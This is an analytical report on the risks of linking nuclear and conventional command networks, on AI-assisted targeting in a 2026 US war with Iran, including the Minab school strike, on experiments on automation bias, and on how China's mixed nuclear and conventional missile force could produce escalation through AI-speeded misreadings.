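Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, gave the best-known defence of shared systems in March 2022. "We don't always try to keep separation between conventional and nuclear command and control," he told the Senate, according to C4ISRNet. "You can't." He added that the United States never had and never would. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can JADC2 Help the Air Force Build a New Nuclear Command* quotes General Gebara, who remembered it differently. He said in 2024 that the nuclear system was "completely separate" from the conventional one when he was a lieutenant. Richard's account fits the history of the equipment better. The Pentagon's command centre has handled both kinds of force since the 1960s, and warning satellites built to detect a Soviet nuclear attack detected Iraq's conventional Scud missiles in 1991. Still, the impossibility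 of complete separation doesn't settle how much the systems should share, and Richard himself said that parts of nuclear command must meet a higher standard.

The practical argument for connecting the networks is that it gives a message more routes. Gebara said that the Air Force used to put a very expensive satellite in a high orbit and stop worrying about it, because nobody could reach it. China and Russia now have weapons that might reach such satellites. If a nuclear order could also travel over conventional or commercial networks, an enemy would have to disable all of the networks to stop it.

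To see when this works, suppose a nuclear communications satellite has an 80 percent chance of surviving the first day of a war, and the military adds three conventional routes that each have a 50 percent chance of lasting that long.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| Nuclear satellite alone | 80% |
| Three independent conventional routes added | 97.5% |
| Same routes, with a 30% chance that one event disables all three | 92% |
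| As above, but conventional traffic on the nuclear satellite attracts attacks and cuts its survival to 50% | 81% |

Extra routes help a great deal, even if they share a weakness. Nearly all the gain disappears in the last row, where the conventional forces also use the nuclear satellite. "Joining" can mean letting nuclear orders travel over conventional networks or letting conventional traffic fill nuclear ones, and the argument about extra routes supports only the first. The real system has other routes, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines, so the actual percentages would be higher in every row.

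The 30 percent stands for things such as a flaw in shared software or a nuclear explosion in space. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's summary, an Atlantic Council report by Hays and Sarah Mineiro warns that such an explosion could disable most unhardened satellites in low orbit within weeks to months. The agency building the military's new low-orbit network doesn't plan to harden its satellites against this. Because of the delay, the network might well survive long enough to carry the first orders but then fail during a longer war, when leaders were trying to limit or end the war.

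The second benefit supporters claim is common data. If nuclear and conventional staffs see the same aircraft positions, they are less likely to send aircraft into each other's way, and a president gets one account of the war instead of two conflicting ones. This is an advantage for synchronisation, which can't work if the two staffs use different clocks and maps. But a single picture can hide the kind of mismatch that revealed that the June 1980 attack warning was false, so a joined network would also need to show staffs where its sources differ.

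Joining the networks should also cost less than building everything twice. Richard wanted nuclear command to benefit fully from the money going into conventional networks, and the Air Force planned to spend about $68 million on research into commercial technology for NC3. Neither Richard nor Gebara estimated the saving. Certifying a shared system to nuclear standards could use up much of it, because engineers would have to recheck the nuclear functions whenever someone updated the conventional software.

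### Entanglement

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the main argument against sharing in *Escalation through Entanglement*, a 2018 article in *International Security*. American warning satellites help to shoot down conventional missiles, and communications satellites carry orders to conventional forces. Acton argued that an enemy would therefore gain by attacking these satellites even in a purely conventional war, and that the attack would also weaken the American nuclear command system, whether or not the enemy intended it.

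Acton described three ways this could lead to nuclear use. Washington might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike, because an enemy planning one would also want to blind the satellites. Or it might read the attack correctly but see that it was losing the sensors that guide missile defences and strikes on enemy launchers. It would need both to limit the damage of a later nuclear war, so it would feel pressure to use them while they still worked. Finally, it might fear that its nuclear forces would soon be unable to receive orders or survive, and so threaten nuclear use, disperse its weapons or even fire first. Each of these reactions could frighten the enemy.

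None of this needs AI, but AI makes it worse in one respect, because the more AI improves JADC2, the more an enemy gains by breaking it.

One argument for sharing equipment between nuclear and conventional forces is that it deters attacks. If hitting a satellite risks nuclear war, an enemy may leave it alone, which also protects the American conventional forces that use it. Pentagon officials have encouraged this view by warning that an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be, in the words of the Congressional Research Service, "highly escalatory". The warning works only if the enemy knows which equipment belongs to NC3 and believes the threat. Both become less likely as more equipment is shared. An enemy could fairly easily believe that the United States would treat an attack on a nuclear command satellite as a grave matter, but not that it would treat every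 jammed data link in the Pacific that way.

Another reply is that leaders would judge such an attack by its context, and there is some evidence for this. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. The radar was part of Russia's nuclear warning system but could also watch the airspace around Ukraine. Moscow did not respond with nuclear weapons, which counts against the claim that escalation is automatic. The case is weaker evidence about a war between nuclear powers, because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with and Russia had other radars and satellites. A US president who lost several warning satellites in one night of a war with China would have much more reason to fear a nuclear strike.

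Separating the systems also has a drawback, because once ESS carries only nuclear traffic, an enemy will know exactly which satellites to destroy to stop an American nuclear response. But it would have no reason to attack them for conventional purposes, and an attack would be much easier to interpret. Acton's argument seems strongest for communications satellites, where the Pentagon has chosen an alternative, and least useful for infrared sensors, where there may not be one.

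In a 2020 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, Rebecca Hersman, then at CSIS, argued that a conflict could jump from a low level to a strategic one through a "wormhole", rather than climb the escalation ladder strategists have long pictured, with leaders pausing on each rung. She counted cyber operations, disinformation and attacks on information systems among the likely openings. Shared networks fit her account well. In a stand-off with no shooting, a hacker who shuts down a data link may think of it as minor harassment, but a nuclear staff has lost a route for the president's orders.

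Hersman describes a possible course of events that no crisis between nuclear states has yet followed to the end. India and Pakistan exchanged large conventional strikes in 2025 and then stopped. Leaders evidently can pause, at least when they can see what is happening to their own forces. A failure in a shared network could leave them unable to see this when they most need to.

### More ways in for an attacker

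Some old nuclear systems are hard to hack because they use analogue equipment with few connections to anything else. Hays finds that the risk grows when engineers attach digital components to them, since those connections can let in malicious software or false data. A network that reaches thousands of conventional units would add many more of these connections. An attacker unable to break into a nuclear command post directly might instead break into a supply depot that exchanges data with it.

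Defenders of joining the networks point to "zero trust", a modern security approach in which every user and device must prove its identity, even inside the network, and can see only what it has permission to see. GAO lists it among the technologies that could help CJADC2. Congress has also required annual reviews of NC3's resistance to cyberattack. These measures make it harder for an intruder to move from the depot to the command post, but they help much less if a correctly identified depot sends false data.

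Engineers can also build one-way links that send warning data to conventional users and let nothing back. These would preserve much of the value of sharing sensors, but synchronisation needs traffic in both directions. A nuclear planner has to know whether the conventional raid on the radars succeeded, and that report comes from the less protected conventional network. For the nuclear planner, the secrecy rules that GAO counts as an obstacle also help keep bad data out.

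### How false confidence could reach a president

Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to find objects in surveillance images with AI, worries less about AI inside NC3 than about AI in the systems around it. He warns that output from non-nuclear AI systems will reach nuclear decision-makers anyway, through intelligence reports, target lists and assessments, and that they may not know AI was involved. Small errors could grow as one model's output becomes another's input. Leaders would then have false confidence in the information they rely on.

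In a hypothetical conventional war, an image program labels a truck as a nuclear missile launcher, with 70 percent confidence. An intelligence summary mentions a "probable launcher". A language model condenses that summary for the regional headquarters and drops "probable". A planning tool then adds the truck to its count of launchers that have left their bases. An adviser has three documents that agree, but should still be only 70 percent sure that the launcher was there, because all three come from one photograph. If they were independent reports, each right 70 percent of the time, and the odds were even beforehand, the adviser could be about 93 percent sure.

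Officials usually answer worries about AI by promising a human in the loop, and Gebara said in 2024 that there would also be "a lot less automation" in nuclear command than in conventional. Neither promise covers this case, in which every person in the chain may have read and approved the document in front of them and nobody has automated anything inside NC3.

Analysts dropped a "probably" or counted one source twice long before AI, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may not differ much from earlier ones. Software might be better than a tired officer at detecting that three reports share a photograph. JADC2 could help here, because its data standards call for descriptive tags on shared information, and a tag could record where each item came from and which programs had altered it. Analysts who retyped data from one system into another were slow, but they read the data as they worked.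 If the network removes those analysts and the tags are missing, errors will spread further than before.

Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear options. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a sergeant who uses a language model to summarise truck movements has no reason to expect the summary to reach a nuclear planner. Shanahan also wants studies that map how conventional systems influence nuclear decisions, though he doubts that any simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis. Staffs that already hold joint exercises could run a more modest test by planting a false report in a conventional feed, tracking how far it travels, and checking whether anyone at the nuclear end can still tell where it came from.

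## AI targeting and planning in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US military used AI to help analyse intelligence and plan the strikes. The war is the best public example of AI helping to coordinate strikes at scale, although Iran has no nuclear weapons and the strikes have been conventional. It also showed how bad data can pass through a targeting network, when an outdated database entry passed every check and led to a missile strike on a school.

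### The Maven Smart System

The main software is the Maven Smart System, whose main builder is the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon effort that Shanahan once ran. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description of Maven. In 2024, Central Command, which is now running the war, fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources. The inputs include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts check the labels. An operator who selects a target sees a ranked list of the aircraft and weapons that could strike it, with the distance, fuel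 and time each would need. The operator can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

Language models let analysts query the data in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft courses of action. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Claude has filled this role in Maven, and press reports say the military used it in Iran. Claude's future in Maven is uncertain because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

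Maven covers only part of the targeting process. Defense One (2026) describes the steps at Central Command. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A weapons specialist matches munitions to targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the result into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for the units. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised in a March video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

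### What the numbers measure

Officials have confirmed that they used AI, but have published little about what it contributed. Cooper didn't name any systems in the video, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. The main figures come from officials, journalists and analysts. They include early counts from Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) and a later one from O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

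| Figure | Source | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, over 2,000 by 5 March | Bloomberg | Press report |
| Over 5,500 targets by 11 March | Cooper, in DefenseScoop | Official statement |
| 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks | Al-Monitor, citing CSIS | Think tank estimate |
| 13,000 targets after one month | O'Connor | Press report |
| Some work cut from hours or days to seconds | Cooper, in DefenseScoop | Official statement, without data |
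| Ten times as many targets in a day as was possible before Maven | CSIS | Think tank's judgement |
| About 20 people matching a staff of over 2,000 | Assessment quoted by CSIS | Army exercises, 2023–24 |

The target counts are consistent, at roughly 430 a day over the first month. The claims about AI are less well supported. Cooper described the opening assault as nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003. If both that and the tenfold figure are right, the 2003 assault was already about five times what CSIS considers possible without Maven. The two comparisons may measure different things, but the tenfold figure is not a reliable estimate of what AI added.

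The staffing figure comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, not from the war. The corps matched the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent strikes in Iraq in 2003, with about a hundredth of the people. This is good evidence of speed, but the assessment includes no comparison of errors. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are better evidence of Maven's early performance than of its performance in Iran.

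The number of targets hit is also a poor measure of whether the campaign worked. O'Connor cites Axios reporting that by July Cooper was telling Washington the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Planners could make the same mistake with a joint nuclear and conventional plan meant to persuade an enemy to stop.

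### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed; O'Connor gives a toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

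The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016 it gained a fence, three public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls, according to Just Security. The agency still labelled it as part of the base in its target coding.

Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* summarises a more detailed account that CNN published in July, based on three sources. Analysts had thousands of targets to update before the war and couldn't finish. They gave priority to moving targets and immediate threats and left fixed sites until later, and some records were more than ten years old. The database displayed automatic warnings that such records needed rechecking. Targets needed a senior officer's approval to reach a strike list, and commanders gave it despite the warnings. An analyst had noted the changes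 at the site, but in a separate digital tool not connected to the official database. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* quotes two sources who said the commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

The role of AI in the school strike is disputed. O'Connor cites reports of over-reliance on it, while Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing its own sources, takes the opposite view. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the strike to American attacks in Afghanistan that hit a medical facility in 2015 and, in 2021, civilians who had been misidentified. The public evidence favours Crootof's view. Nobody has shown that a model misidentified the school, and old records have caused wrongful strikes before. But AI may have contributed indirectly, by letting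 staff prepare more targets without helping analysts update more records.

A long target list can leave little time to check each target. If 20 people, the size of the cell in the Army exercises, each spent a 12-hour shift only reviewing targets, they would have 240 working hours between them, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Real planners have longer because they choose many targets months in advance. But an early review is useful only if someone looks again before the strike, and at Minab nobody appears to have compared the old record with current images.

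The military has been slow to learn from the error. Cohen reports that two quick damage assessments were complete within a week, but by early July leaders had not ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. Central Command received the findings in April, and O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them. Harici reports that cuts before the war had also reduced Central Command's civilian-harm specialists from ten to one. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration ended the wider programme in 2025. That programme had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack.

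The military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the school strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. This is a good use of AI, because a program can compare old and new images of every target in the time an analyst takes to compare a few. But Maven can't correct the official databases, and a commander in a hurry can still dismiss its flags.

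### Experiments on automation bias

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Psychologists have tested the concern behind this warning, mostly outside the military.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one of the standard experiments on automation bias, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students in a simulated cockpit watched gauges that were always accurate, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although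 the gauges contradicted it. Professionals are vulnerable too. In a 1998 flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed about 55 percent of the automation failures that no alarm announced.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, used a task closer to targeting. Its 558 participants, who were not soldiers, briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then identified one from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

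How much people trust AI advice depends on how much they know about AI, but the relationship is not linear. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore leave an officer more likely to over-trust AI than no training would.

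None of these experiments tested trained targeting staff using Maven, and a robot that guesses is much worse than any system a military would buy. But the experiments do suggest why a low error rate can mislead. If a program proposed 1,000 targets and 10 were wrong, reviewers who missed errors at the unaided students' rate would let through 0.3 of the wrong targets on average, compared with about 4 at the aided students' rate.

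Minab only partly fits this pattern. In the experiments people trusted a machine that was wrong, whereas CNN's sources describe commanders who overrode an automatic warning that was right. If hundreds of records carried the same warning, a commander could have learned very little from it about which one concealed a school. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides.

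### What would carry over to nuclear forces

Combining data is the part of Maven most transferable to nuclear staff work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that staffs used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Nuclear staffs also draw on scattered systems, and a program that gathered the data for them could leave more time for analysis, provided it showed its sources.

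Logistics calculations should also carry over to nuclear missions. A bomber's fuel, distance and flying time are the same whichever weapon it carries, and engineers can test these calculations on ordinary flights. Much conflict checking should carry over too. If a program has kept hundreds of real missions a day out of each other's way, that is useful evidence that it could do the same for nuclear missions, although these add constraints such as the distance aircraft must keep from the explosion.

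Choosing targets and judging the effects of strikes carry over to nuclear war much less well. In a conventional war, a military can improve its software by comparing predictions with results. If evaluators checked 3,000 strikes and found no mistaken targets, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 1 in 1,000. At 430 strikes a day, the war with Iran produced about that many cases each week, but the military could learn from them only by examining them. The only nuclear strikes in war took place in August 1945, against a country with no nuclear weapons, and simulations can't replace the missing evidence.

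Tolerance for error is also far lower for nuclear strikes. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 across 13,000 conventional targets would mean about 13 wrongful strikes. That would be terrible, but a government might accept it in a large war. The same rate in a plan with ten nuclear weapons gives a 1 percent chance that at least one hits the wrong target, which few leaders would accept. Some conventional safeguards would make no sense for nuclear weapons. With better records, a Tomahawk could have destroyed the base at Minab without hitting the school next door, but a nuclear weapon aimed correctly at the base would have destroyed both.

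The conditions were also easier than they would be in a war between nuclear powers. Iran could not cut off Maven's data by attacking American satellites and command posts, as China or Russia might.

### How AI in a conventional war can raise nuclear risk

In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon, and named Iran as the most notable recent case of the department using AI for intelligence analysis and planning. Three days earlier, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* had argued that the same kind of AI was coming to the nuclear arsenal. Its concern was "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattack, sabotage or air strikes to try to stop enemy missiles before they take off. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most left-of-launch work counts as conventional and could advance quickly while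 AI in nuclear command remained a low priority.

SIPRI's 2025 paper argues that AI can raise nuclear risk even when it is used entirely outside nuclear systems. Software that shortens the time between detecting something and responding to it leaves leaders less time to notice a misunderstanding. The wording of a summary or the layout of a map may also lead them to an escalatory conclusion, even if the program recommends nothing. The paper distinguishes puzzles, such as where a missile will land, from mysteries, such as what an enemy intends. AI is good at puzzles, but nuclear crises depend heavily on mysteries. A program may correctly report that launchers have left their base but be unable to determine whether their crews are preparing to attack or hiding because they fear an attack.

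The second part of SIPRI's argument concerns counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's military forces, including its retaliatory nuclear weapons. AI that finds mobile missiles faster could make a conventional attack on them look feasible, which would tempt the attacker and create the same pressure to fire early as tracking submarines would. A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen to a small arsenal, assuming the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each launcher.

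| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors out of 20 | Chance that none of 20 survive | Chance that none of 100 survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% | Almost zero |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 37% |

An increase from 80 to 95 percent turns a hopeless attack on 20 launchers into a gamble that a reckless leader might consider, but an attack on 100 launchers remains hopeless. This gives a state with a small arsenal a reason to build more weapons, and SIPRI thinks fear of such an attack is probably one reason for China's build-up.

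Iran's missile sites were among the main targets, so the war offers some evidence of how well such attacks work. After ten days, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 percent, but Iran was still firing nearly nine months into the war. Part of the fall may reflect Iran saving its missiles, so the figure does not measure how many launchers were destroyed. Even a 90 percent success rate would be far too low against a nuclear force, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities.

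The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within 24 hours, and SIPRI counts the command systems needed for retaliation among counterforce targets. Leaders of a nervous nuclear state might conclude that they too could die in the first hours of a conventional war, which would give them reason to disperse their weapons early or relax the controls on them. They would have that reason even if they didn't believe AI had made a perfect disarming attack possible, as long as they thought the US government might believe it.

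Better information can also encourage restraint. A president who can see that an enemy's nuclear launchers are still in their garrisons has less reason to fear an imminent attack. Software that flags a school could also flag a radar that serves an enemy's nuclear warning system. SIPRI wants military users of AI to check information across several sources and learn to challenge its recommendations.

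The reply is right about what the technology can do, but Minab is a warning against relying on it. Information that could have stopped the strike existed there, and commanders under pressure went ahead anyway. A flag on a nuclear-related radar would restrain commanders only if the rules required them to hold the strike until someone had resolved the flag. A state also can't easily prove that its surveillance is meant to reassure, because a president can use the images to confirm that launchers haven't moved and a targeting officer can use the same images to locate them.

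## China's nuclear and conventional missile force

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) Rocket Force operates China's land-based nuclear and conventional missiles, sometimes under the same local headquarters. At least one missile, the DF-26, can carry either kind of warhead. An enemy trying to destroy China's conventional missiles could therefore hit nuclear ones, and software that moves or detects both kinds together could make them harder to tell apart.

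China's missile force began with nuclear weapons only. *Making Sense of China's Missile Forces* (Logan, 2019) describes how China later added a large conventional force for regional wars. The nuclear part has also grown quickly, from about 290 warheads in 2019 to an estimated 620. Some American officials believe China wants parity with the United States. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that the main motive is fear that American strikes and missile defences could leave China unable to retaliate. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, still far fewer than the United States has.

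### Shared bases and a shared missile

The fullest independent account is *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists. It counts about 45 missile brigades, of which roughly 34 have nuclear-capable missiles or will soon get them. Six regional headquarters, which China calls bases, command the brigades. The brigade list in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) shows that four of the six have both nuclear-capable and purely conventional brigades. Base 61, across the strait from Taiwan, has three nuclear-capable brigades and five purely conventional ones, though some entries have question marks.

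The DF-26 missile travels on a truck and has a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach the American bases on Guam. The Pentagon counted 18 launchers in 2018 and 300 in 2025, when it also counted 550 missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has assigned perhaps 100 nuclear warheads to the DF-26, so most of the missiles probably have conventional missions.

Some sources have claimed that crews can quickly switch any DF-26 between nuclear and conventional warheads, perhaps even after loading the missile onto its truck. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that switching is harder, because a nuclear mission needs special hardware, software and people. The Pentagon lists three variants of the missile, and in September 2025 China paraded a conventional one, the DF-26D. If each variant takes only one kind of warhead, the ambiguity depends on whether an enemy can tell the variants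 apart, not on whether crews can swap warheads in the field. One brigade, at Korla in the far west, reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions.

### Two lines of command

China's nuclear and conventional missiles are more integrated than the command over them. According to research summarised in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), regional joint headquarters direct conventional campaigns. Nuclear orders would probably go straight to the launch units from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi Jinping chairs. If this is right, the Korla brigade would answer to one headquarters for its conventional missiles and to another for its nuclear ones. The sensors are less separate, because the regional headquarters reportedly collect and analyse early-warning data too.

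China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles, in a central store in the Qinling mountains and smaller regional ones. A special unit at each base stores and transports the warheads. Analysts describe six stages of alert, from everyday readiness through three levels of preparation to a preparatory order and then the order to launch. This arrangement gives people several chances to stop before a launch. It also fits the system that *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) describes, which China built for retaliation with land-based missiles.

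Launch on warning would remove some of those chances. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards it, under the name "early warning counterstrike". It cites hundreds of new silos, probably five early-warning satellites, and exercises in responding to a warning. Erickson (2025) quotes the Pentagon's account of one exercise in which the PLA launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. In another exercise, in November 2021, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the troops to launch on the spot. The published account didn't specify whether the missiles were nuclear or conventional.

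Kristensen and colleagues accept that China is practising fast launches but doubt that this proves a change of policy. China may want the ability to fire quickly in a crisis without planning to fire on a warning alone. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos, but the researchers found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. They think recent purges of Rocket Force commanders make Xi less likely to hand over warheads in peacetime.

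Chinese doctrine aims to bring the nuclear and conventional missile forces closer together. A 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, translated by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, calls for the "organic integration" of nuclear counterattack and conventional strike. China has not published how its staffs would do this, so outsiders know much more about the bases the two forces share than about any joint plan.

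### What Chinese authors want from AI

PLA writings describe three overlapping phases of modernisation: mechanisation, "informatisation" and "intelligentisation". *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explains that informatisation uses information technology to improve command and precision strikes. Intelligentisation would add AI.

Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, finds four main hopes in Chinese military publications: that AI will process data faster and more accurately, give commanders a better picture of the battlefield, speed up decisions and improve war games. These resemble American hopes for joint planning. Some civilian academics add that AI could reduce nuclear danger. Saalman cites an argument in a 2018 Tsinghua University report that better reconnaissance gives leaders credible information when they don't trust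 each other. Saalman also cites a 2022 article by a scholar at Dalian Maritime University, who expected AI to make early warning more reliable.

The main Chinese fear, according to the same Tsinghua report, is that if American AI can track mobile launchers, leaders in Beijing may doubt that enough of them would survive to retaliate. The report suggests that a threatened state could harden its silos, deceive the enemy's software or attack its sensors. Hardening is fairly safe, but attacking American satellites carries the dangers that Acton described, and the report warns that this kind of arms race could cause accidental escalation.

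Chinese authors also worry about their own systems. Yuan reports that trust in AI for nuclear command is low because its errors are hard to predict or explain and an enemy could corrupt its training data. Neither side could easily work out what the other's AI would recommend. Lawfare cites scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force who expect AI to make crises harder to control. These concerns resemble American ones partly because Chinese authors read American research closely. The Central Military Commission may not share these specialists' views.

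### How far AI has reached the nuclear forces

There is little public evidence that China uses AI in nuclear command. Yuan writes that information is "hard to come by". *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both Washington and Beijing as opaque on the subject. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect.

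The evidence is better for weapons and sensors. Saalman concludes from technical, media and industry reports that China has built AI-enabled precision guidance and manoeuvring into the DF-26, and decision aids into radars and early-warning platforms. Only the radars and early-warning platforms are relevant to the decision to launch.

The PLA is openly keen to use AI in conventional war. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the China specialist Larry Wortzel, who sees an aggressive push to use AI to find and strike targets, alongside China's agreement with the United States that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Wortzel fears that an enemy might misread which decisions are made by people and which by AI. The danger is greatest where nuclear and conventional missiles share a base, because software for conventional operations could move nuclear-capable launchers without being part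 of nuclear command.

### A dispersal that looks like preparation

In a hypothetical war over Taiwan, American aircraft destroy part of a DF-26 garrison. Chinese planning software calculates which other units are in danger and proposes moving 40 launchers from three brigades at once. It ranks the launchers by how exposed they are, regardless of the kind of warhead each is meant to carry. The plan also moves the trucks that transport nuclear warheads, because their depot is within range of American missiles. An officer approves the plan.

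American software compares satellite images and radio traffic with past Chinese exercises, in which launchers and warhead trucks left several garrisons together mainly when the PLA was practising a nuclear launch. The software therefore reports that China is probably preparing to use nuclear weapons. No missile is in flight, but a planning tool calculates that the launchers will be much harder to hit once they reach their tunnels, so the American commander would have to begin any attack within an hour.

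Four people or groups could still correct the mistake. The times below are invented, and they compare a war in which both staffs coordinate by hand with one in which both use fast software.

| Who could correct it | Check | Time the check takes | Time available by hand | Time available with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese officer approving the move | Ask Beijing whether the warhead trucks should stay put | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
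| American image analyst | See whether the trucks drive to the launchers or to shelters | 90 minutes | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| American commander | Ask staff what else could explain the movement | 10 minutes | 3 hours | 15 minutes |
| President's staff | Ask the Chinese government | 4 hours | 8 hours | 30 minutes |

Done by hand, the whole sequence takes 21 hours, which leaves time for every check. With software it takes one hour, which leaves time only for the commander's question. The software speeds up the movement, the detection and the planning, but it can't make a truck arrive sooner or get officials in Beijing to answer the telephone.

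Faster Chinese coordination also removes evidence of why launchers are moving. If staffs coordinated the units manually, those nearest the air strike would probably leave first, and an analyst could see that they were escaping the bombs. When 40 launchers leave within minutes of each other, their order of departure no longer provides that evidence.

Another problem is that the American software was trained on data from before the Chinese software existed. Suppose leaders put the chance of real nuclear preparation at 10 percent before seeing the images, and that real preparation produces this pattern 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that an ordinary conventional dispersal produced it only 5 percent of the time when staffs worked by hand, but produces it 90 percent of the time with the new Chinese software.

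| Chinese method of dispersal | Chance that the pattern means nuclear preparation |
|---|---|
| By hand | 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) = 68% |
| With software | 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.81) = 10% |

The pattern is now almost useless as a warning, but a model trained on the old exercises would still output 68 percent. To correct that figure, someone has to know that the Chinese method has changed, and better cameras would not help with that.

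Suppose the American commander sends nuclear-capable bombers to other airfields for safety instead of attacking. Chinese software detects the bombers moving soon after a strike on a missile base and reports a possible attack on China's nuclear forces. The Central Military Commission then raises the alert, and crews start to bring warheads to the launchers. The original American report was false, but new images now appear to confirm it. People can still stop, because the commission must give further orders before anyone launches, but they now have to persuade each other to do so despite real evidence.

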